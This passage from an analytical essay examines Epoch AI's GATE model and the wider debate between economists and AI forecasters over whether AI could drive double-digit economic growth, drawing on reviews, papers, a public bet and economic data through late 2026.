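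Edelman told Sevilla in their podcast that the investment model was her biggest disagreement with GATE. Her rule, that investors put in about ten times AI's annual revenue, fits actual spending much better. With the AI Futures Project's revenue estimate of $20 billion for late 2025, it implies investment of $200 billion, about half of what the four companies spent that year. If revenue then grew fourfold, the rule implies $800 billion for 2026, close to what the companies planned.

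In the same conversation, Sevilla said that investors' caution was at the core of why Epoch AI's economic modelling "has been so aggressive". He said that investors hesitate to bet heavily at the start because the technology might disappoint, and that this is hard to include in a model that assumes continued scaling. If investment follows revenue, GATE's loop can still run, but each round has to wait for customers to pay for the last one. The jump in growth in 2027 then disappears, and the later dates in Sevilla's own forecast become easier to understand.

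### What GATE leaves out

| Missing from GATE | Likely effect on its growth figures |
|---|---|
| Robots for physical tasks | Too high |
| Competition and market power | Probably too high |
| Limits on training data | Too high |
| Limits on how fast chips can exchange data in very large training runs | Too high |
| AI-driven progress in other technology | Too low |

GATE's lack of robots matters most for the claim of explosive growth. In the model, a digital worker with enough compute can lay bricks as easily as it can write code. By Barnett's count, only about a third of tasks can be done remotely, so remote work alone could in principle produce the result for 30% automation. But growth above 30% a year requires AI to do 50% to 70% of tasks, many of them physical.

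The effect of market structure is harder to assess. Competition could make companies release AI sooner, while a dominant company might hold it back to keep prices high. Rival companies also duplicate one another's training runs, which a single planner would not do. The shortage of training data is likely to be worst for physical work, where collecting examples is slow and expensive.

The omission of other technological progress works in the opposite direction. In GATE, AI never invents better medicines or more efficient factories, and the technology term A stays constant. Including such discoveries could make growth accelerate without limit, which would be hard to handle in a model whose planner weighs all future consumption. This omission could eventually outweigh several of the others, but it does little to support the forecast for 2027, because discoveries take time to spread through the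 economy.

### What reviewers made of it

The economist Ben Golub reviewed the paper for Epoch AI and recommended publication, possibly in a leading economics journal. He praised its treatment of bottlenecks and its distinction between better chips and better software, which he had not seen in earlier economic models. His one real disagreement was with the idea of accumulating labour. He argued that companies accumulate algorithms and chips, while digital workers can be switched on and off as needed. This objection affects the model's description more than its mathematics, because more chips still allow more digital workers to run.

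Golub has more serious doubts about the bottleneck formula. GATE keeps r fixed throughout the transition, but the relationship between people and AI is likely to change as AI improves. An AI that begins by doing routine work for experts might later supervise or replace them. He thought letting r change could alter many of the model's broad conclusions. He also questioned whether the world underinvests in AI research, since developers ignore some of its potential harms as well as some of its benefits.

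In a 2025 podcast episode, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin objected that GATE uses the same elasticity for every pair of tasks. Benzell asked how anyone could estimate how well trimming a hedge substitutes for driving a bus. In his view, a minority of tasks that are very hard to replace will limit growth, even if most tasks substitute easily for one another. The source of the elasticity's default value supports this criticism, because *GATE* takes it from studies of how easily capital replaces labour across the whole economy, not how easily one task replaces another.

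Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand. They tried the most pessimistic settings the online version allows and still got 10% growth in 2030. Potlogea and Ho think fast growth should be taken seriously because the model predicts it under different assumptions. Benzell considers this a flaw, because a useful model should allow for the possibility that growth never takes off. His objection is persuasive where the allowed settings rule out ordinary growth in advance. He would also let users set the saving rate, which would directly address the model's worst prediction. Benzell and Fradkin still valued GATE as a way for AI researchers and economists to compare their assumptions.

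### Faster software and an ageing model

GATE's assumptions about software now look too cautious. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), chief science officer Jared Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, less than twice the figure GATE gives for the largest run at the start of 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) had estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times more efficient each year, compared with GATE's starting rate of 1.7 times.

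At 1.7 times a year, software takes 13 years to become a thousand times more efficient, and at six times a year it takes about four. Faster improvement would let the planner reach a given level of automation with fewer chips, which could reduce the implausible investment. But GATE also caps software efficiency, by default at 10,000 times its 2025 level, although the paper gives 100,000 elsewhere. At six times a year, software would reach the lower cap in about five years, so updating the rate of improvement without reconsidering the cap would only make the slowdown come sooner.

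Some of the measured gain may also be less useful than it looks. The compute needed to match an older model often falls faster than new abilities appear, and effective compute does not distinguish between the two kinds of progress. Kaplan's account reduces this concern, since some of the Claude models trained with so little compute did advance the frontier.

Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Sevilla likewise expects algorithms to improve in step with the computing power available for experiments. In GATE, software research requires money but uses none of the compute that the planner divides between training and running AI models. If experiments were a third use of that compute, a slowdown in chip production would also slow how fast algorithms improve.

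Epoch AI planned to update GATE regularly and, when it released the model in March 2025, promised a detailed technical paper on the model's predictions. Potlogea and Ho's article provided a shorter analysis that June. In November 2026, Epoch AI's user guide for GATE mentioned neither a revision nor the longer paper. In the guide, Epoch AI advises readers to use GATE to study the general dynamics of automation, and to treat its results as consequences of the chosen assumptions, not as Epoch AI's own forecasts.

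## Why many economists expect much less, and how the dispute stands

At the end of their podcast, Sevilla said he expected economists to call him and Edelman insane for predicting growth of 10% a year by 2035, and AI researchers to call them insane for predicting only 10%. Edelman had more sympathy for the economists. In the fifteen months since, both groups have quantified their objections.

### The argument that economists are too cautious

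Sevilla had already discussed economists' doubts in early 2025 in the first episode of Epoch AI's podcast, where Erdil and Besiroglu made most of the argument. Besiroglu described telling a development economist over dinner that growth could plausibly reach 30% a year. The economist asked whether he meant 30% a decade, and started laughing once he understood that Besiroglu did mean a year.

Their case rests on the same idea as GATE, that AI would let investment increase the supply of labour. Sevilla's summary was that labour holds growth back today, and that once AI removes that limit, growth will keep accelerating until land or energy imposes another.

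Erdil suggested a way to judge how far off the next limit is. He said growth economists tend to accept that the world could keep growing at its present rate for another 200 or 300 years. At 3% a year, the economy would be about 370 times larger after 200 years. If the planet has room for that, Erdil saw no physical reason why AI could not produce the same expansion in 20 years, which would require growth of 34% a year.

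This is a good reply to anyone who thinks natural resources rule out explosive growth, but it is weaker on timing. Two centuries are long enough to open mines, build power stations and invent substitutes for whatever runs short, but 20 years may not be. The argument also assumes that AI will be able to do physical work. Erdil did not expect a dramatic acceleration within ten years, only perhaps a few extra percentage points of growth.

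The two sides also interpret past growth differently. Growth has been fairly steady for about 70 years, and Erdil argued that someone who knew nothing about AI might give even odds that it stays steady for another 70. Some economists quoted in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* stressed that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. In the survey behind that report, the median respondent in each of the five groups, including employees of AI companies, expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but growth of only 2.5% a year. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that starting beliefs about growth may explain the disagreement more than beliefs about AI do.

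### Acemoglu's estimate

One of the lowest well-known estimates comes from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect within ten years by the saving in each. He assumed that AI could be used for about 20% of US tasks and that companies would find it worthwhile for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with AI assistants suggested that they cut labour costs by about 27%. Since labour makes up a little over half of all costs, the total cost of the affected tasks would fall by about 15%.

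4.6% × 15% ≈ 0.7%

This is the productivity gain over the whole decade. Once companies have added machines and buildings to match, the standard growth model gives a rise in output of about 4.6% × 27%, or 1.2%, which would add only about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth.

Sevilla's rule of thumb is the same calculation with a larger cost saving. If AI does a task almost for free, it saves 100% of the labour cost, so automating 1% of tasks adds 1% to output.

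| Over ten years | Acemoglu | Sevilla, remote tasks only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI takes on | 4.6% | 30% | 6.5 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 100% | 3.7 |
| Extra output | 1.2% | 30% | 24 |

The share of tasks therefore explains more of the gap than the saving does. It is also the number most likely to be out of date, because Acemoglu's 23% came from a study of whether computer vision was worth installing, and the price of a given level of AI performance has since fallen steeply.

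Phil Trammell, an economist at Stanford, described a deeper weakness in the method on a later Epoch AI podcast. His example came from Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI, who co-wrote the estimates of AI's reach that Acemoglu used. Mishkin had to write Trammell an email and then discuss it with him on a call. AI could have written the email, but she would then have had to study its wording before the call, so it was quicker to write it herself. Automating just one of the two tasks would have saved her no time. If much work is like this, growth will arrive later than a count of tasks implies, and then more suddenly. Acemoglu's figure would then be a poor guide to the long run, and Sevilla's rule would predict too much growth in the early years.

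In October 2026, Acemoglu posted a series of questions about AI. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects them with Gans's replies. Acemoglu had "no doubt" that current models have impressive capabilities, but thought that AI companies may be creating "distorted intelligence rather than superintelligence", by which he means systems that pursue goals on their own but lack the general, well-adapted intelligence people have. If he is right, AI could do very well on tests and still be unsuited to many jobs, but his argument does not imply a new growth figure.

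### What double-digit growth would require

A stronger objection comes from economists who expect AI to improve very quickly. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call themselves "extremely bullish" about the technology. They still consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline.

Moll and Imas advise people to think about how rich a country will become before choosing a growth rate. Doubling output in 15 years takes growth of only 4.7% a year, while growth of 16.6% would multiply it tenfold. The disagreement looks smaller when this test is applied to Sevilla's forecast. If growth rises in even steps from 2% in 2025 to 4% in 2030 and 10% in 2035, the economy ends up 1.7 times its 2025 size, compared with 1.55 times under steady growth of 4.5%. The paths separate widely only if growth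 stays at 10% or more after 2035. Sevilla gives even odds of full cognitive automation by the mid-2040s, which is also after the period Moll and Imas discuss. They and Sevilla disagree mostly about how unlikely the fast path is.

Moll and Imas accept that an ordinary textbook model can produce an AI-driven explosion in growth, but they argue that this would happen in practice only if five conditions all held at the same time.

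Automation would have to be fast and reach the whole economy. On the early-2025 podcast, Sevilla answered that companies quickly built what they needed for remote work once the pandemic forced them to. But the people who moved to remote work were still responsible for the results. When companies give a task to AI, they must decide who checks its work and who is responsible for mistakes, which is likely to take longer.

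People would also have to keep spending heavily on whatever AI makes cheap. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), Cambridge economist Diane Coyle explains why they may not. In the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work three hours to afford an hour of comfortable reading light. By the late twentieth, they had to work less than half a second. Modern life depends on electricity, yet generating it accounts for only about 2% of UK output. Coyle expects AI's share of the economy to shrink in the same way, while value moves to human relationships, trust and handmade goods. An industry that makes up 30% of the economy and grows 30% a year adds nine percentage points to annual growth. Once its share has fallen to 2%, the same growth rate adds only 0.6 points.

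Erdil and Besiroglu reply that critics who raise such objections seldom quantify the limit, and that they underestimate AI that can replace people across a wide range of work, which electricity never could. This reply is convincing for a world in which AI and robots can do nearly everything, because little human work would be left for spending to shift to. But Sevilla expects 10% growth before then, while most working time still goes to tasks that need a body, so Coyle's objection applies in full.

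Someone must be able to buy the extra output, and companies must be willing to invest in producing it. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argued that mass automation would shrink the economy because workers are also its customers. Erdil answered on the podcast that humanity as a whole would get richer even if wages collapsed, since people would own the land, resources and capital that AI made more valuable. Sevilla compared these owners to an aristocracy living on inherited property, and noted that such fortunes tend to disappear. So total income need not fall, but most people own little property, and their ability to keep spending would depend on taxes and benefits, which the forecast leaves out.

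Moll and Imas's fourth condition is that AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of what the economy gains. Sevilla does not account for such losses separately in his forecast, though they fit his view that more things could slow progress than speed it up.

The last condition is that AI automates research and makes technology advance explosively. Sevilla is closer to the economists on this point. In his forecast for 2034, science and the economy move about three times as fast as today, which he equates with growth of 6% to 10%. He would need to assume explosive progress only to forecast much higher growth.

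Moll has bet on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms he and Andrew Ho agreed in August with three opponents, including the philosopher William MacAskill. Moll and Ho will pay $240,000 in total if, by the end of 2033, US output per person rises within a year to at least 15% above its previous peak. Otherwise they will receive $60,000. The opponents break even if the chance of such growth is 20%. The bet tests more aggressive forecasts than Sevilla's, since Moll would win even if growth reached 10% in 2034, exactly as Sevilla describes.

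### How much automation the economists' own model needs

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute in September 2026, presents three scenarios that help show where the disagreement lies. In the paper's model, AI takes over cognitive tasks and displaced workers have to find other jobs. The paper attaches no probabilities to the scenarios.

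| Scenario | Growth a year by 2030 | Output in 2030 compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 2.4% | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | 5.4% | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | 15.4% | 32% higher |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Wages are 11.5% lower in cognitive jobs and 34% higher in other jobs than they would have been without AI.

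Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5, the pessimistic value in Barnett's calculation, and include no advances in robotics, yet growth in their model still passes 10%. This supports Sevilla's claim that cognitive automation alone could bring double-digit growth for a time, if it happens fast enough. The model also leaves out the loss of demand that worries Ford, so its extreme figure is probably too high for the automation it assumes. Research contributes little in any scenario, well under 1% of labour productivity, because it still depends on physical tasks. Korinek and colleagues regard that as a lower bound, since their model omits some of the ways research and automation speed each other up.

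Charles Jones, one of the model's authors, has also studied past automation. Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that the productivity of machines has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of people doing comparable tasks. Automation mainly helps by moving work from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. The tasks left to people are the "weak links" that hold the rest back. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* points out that the building blocks of this analysis would have been familiar a decade ago and have little to do with AI in particular. Optimists are unlikely to find it persuasive, because they expect AI to leave few weak links. Past growth can't settle whether they are right, because that depends on AI and robots.

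### The criticism that Sevilla is too slow

The AI Futures Project thinks progress will be far quicker. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. If AI systems that do this research can design better versions of themselves, each improvement could bring the next one sooner.

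Sevilla's main reason for doubt is that better algorithms come from experiments, and large experiments need computing power. A million brilliant AI researchers would soon be waiting for chips. Edelman agrees and concludes that if growth in computing power falls to a tenth of its current pace, progress in algorithms will slow by the same factor. Sevilla adds that AI researchers also need chips to run, so the companies with the most computing power would keep their advantage even if experiments mattered less.

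He also expects diminishing returns to extra researchers and extra intelligence. He argues that there seems to be a limit to how well anyone can choose the next experiment. A million scientists working on the problem would eventually settle on a design that others could recognise as sensible. Sevilla admits he has no "rigorous argument" for this.

Edelman imagined the million researchers running a million different experiments instead of perfecting one. She first suggested that a thousandfold increase in researchers could advance science by a decade or two. When Sevilla called a decade of progress in one year "wild", she lowered her estimate to something like three years in an average field. She also said that if progress turned out not to depend on computing power for experiments, superintelligence would follow almost immediately after AI research was automated. She thought the ending of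 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario would then look basically correct.

Trammell's discussion of research gives some support to each of them. He says there is a limit to how much engineers can improve an assembly line in five minutes, however many of them a company brings in, which favours Sevilla. But the limit exists partly because human minds exchange information slowly, and a larger AI could avoid that problem by working as a single mind.

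If the AI Futures Project is right, cognitive automation will arrive years before Sevilla's most likely date. Growth might not arrive equally early, because companies would still have to reorganise their work and manufacturers would still have to build the robots, unless superintelligent AI found ways to shorten those steps too.

### The economic evidence up to December 2026

US output grew at an annual rate of 1.5% in the second quarter of 2026, below the 2.1% that markets expected, according to *AI正在重写经济增长* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The day the figure came out, the investor Cathie Wood predicted double-digit growth, citing a 25-fold rise in AI token use in a year. The article's response is that GDP measures the value of output, not the amount of activity. One weak quarter cannot refute a forecast of 4% growth around 2030, but it gives no sign that growth has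 begun to accelerate.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that the boom in data-centre construction had raised US output by only about 0.3%, because the country imports most of the equipment. Including the accompanying rise in share prices brings the estimate to 0.6%. Sevilla and Edelman's path to 4% growth relies partly on this kind of spending, which will help US growth much less than world growth unless more of the equipment production moves to the United States. Furman's estimate excludes productivity gains, and he sees only small and debatable signs of them so far.

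AI companies' revenue is growing quickly but from a low base. The AI Futures Project's estimate of $20 billion a year in late 2025 was less than 0.1% of US output. If revenue quadrupled over the following year, the extra $60 billion would add only 0.2% to output, even if none of it replaced other spending. Several more years of such growth would make AI revenue clearly visible in the national figures.

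A large rise in productivity should appear first in software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Evidently, writing code was not the only limit on output, as economists who stress bottlenecks would expect. The study cannot show how much better the released software became, or how much code companies wrote for their own use.

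Employment figures are harder to interpret. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) covers a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from people companies never hired, and the report names AI as a possible cause. But the decline began when AI could do very little office work, so something else probably started it. If AI is now replacing these workers, output per worker should be rising noticeably, but Furman finds only faint signs of that.

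Official statistics may miss part of the effect. Epoch AI estimated in August 2026 that they understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points. Adding this to the second-quarter figure gives 1.8%, which is still ordinary growth.

New products create a larger problem for measurement. Trammell imagines an economy that produces only horses. Doubling the number of horses doubles its GDP, so GDP can rise without limit, yet no number of horses would give their owner what a middle-class American enjoys today. AI might bring cures or inventions that people value far more than the growth figures suggest. Moll and Imas also think GDP may miss some of AI's benefits, so life could improve very quickly even if Moll wins his bet and Sevilla's growth forecast fails.
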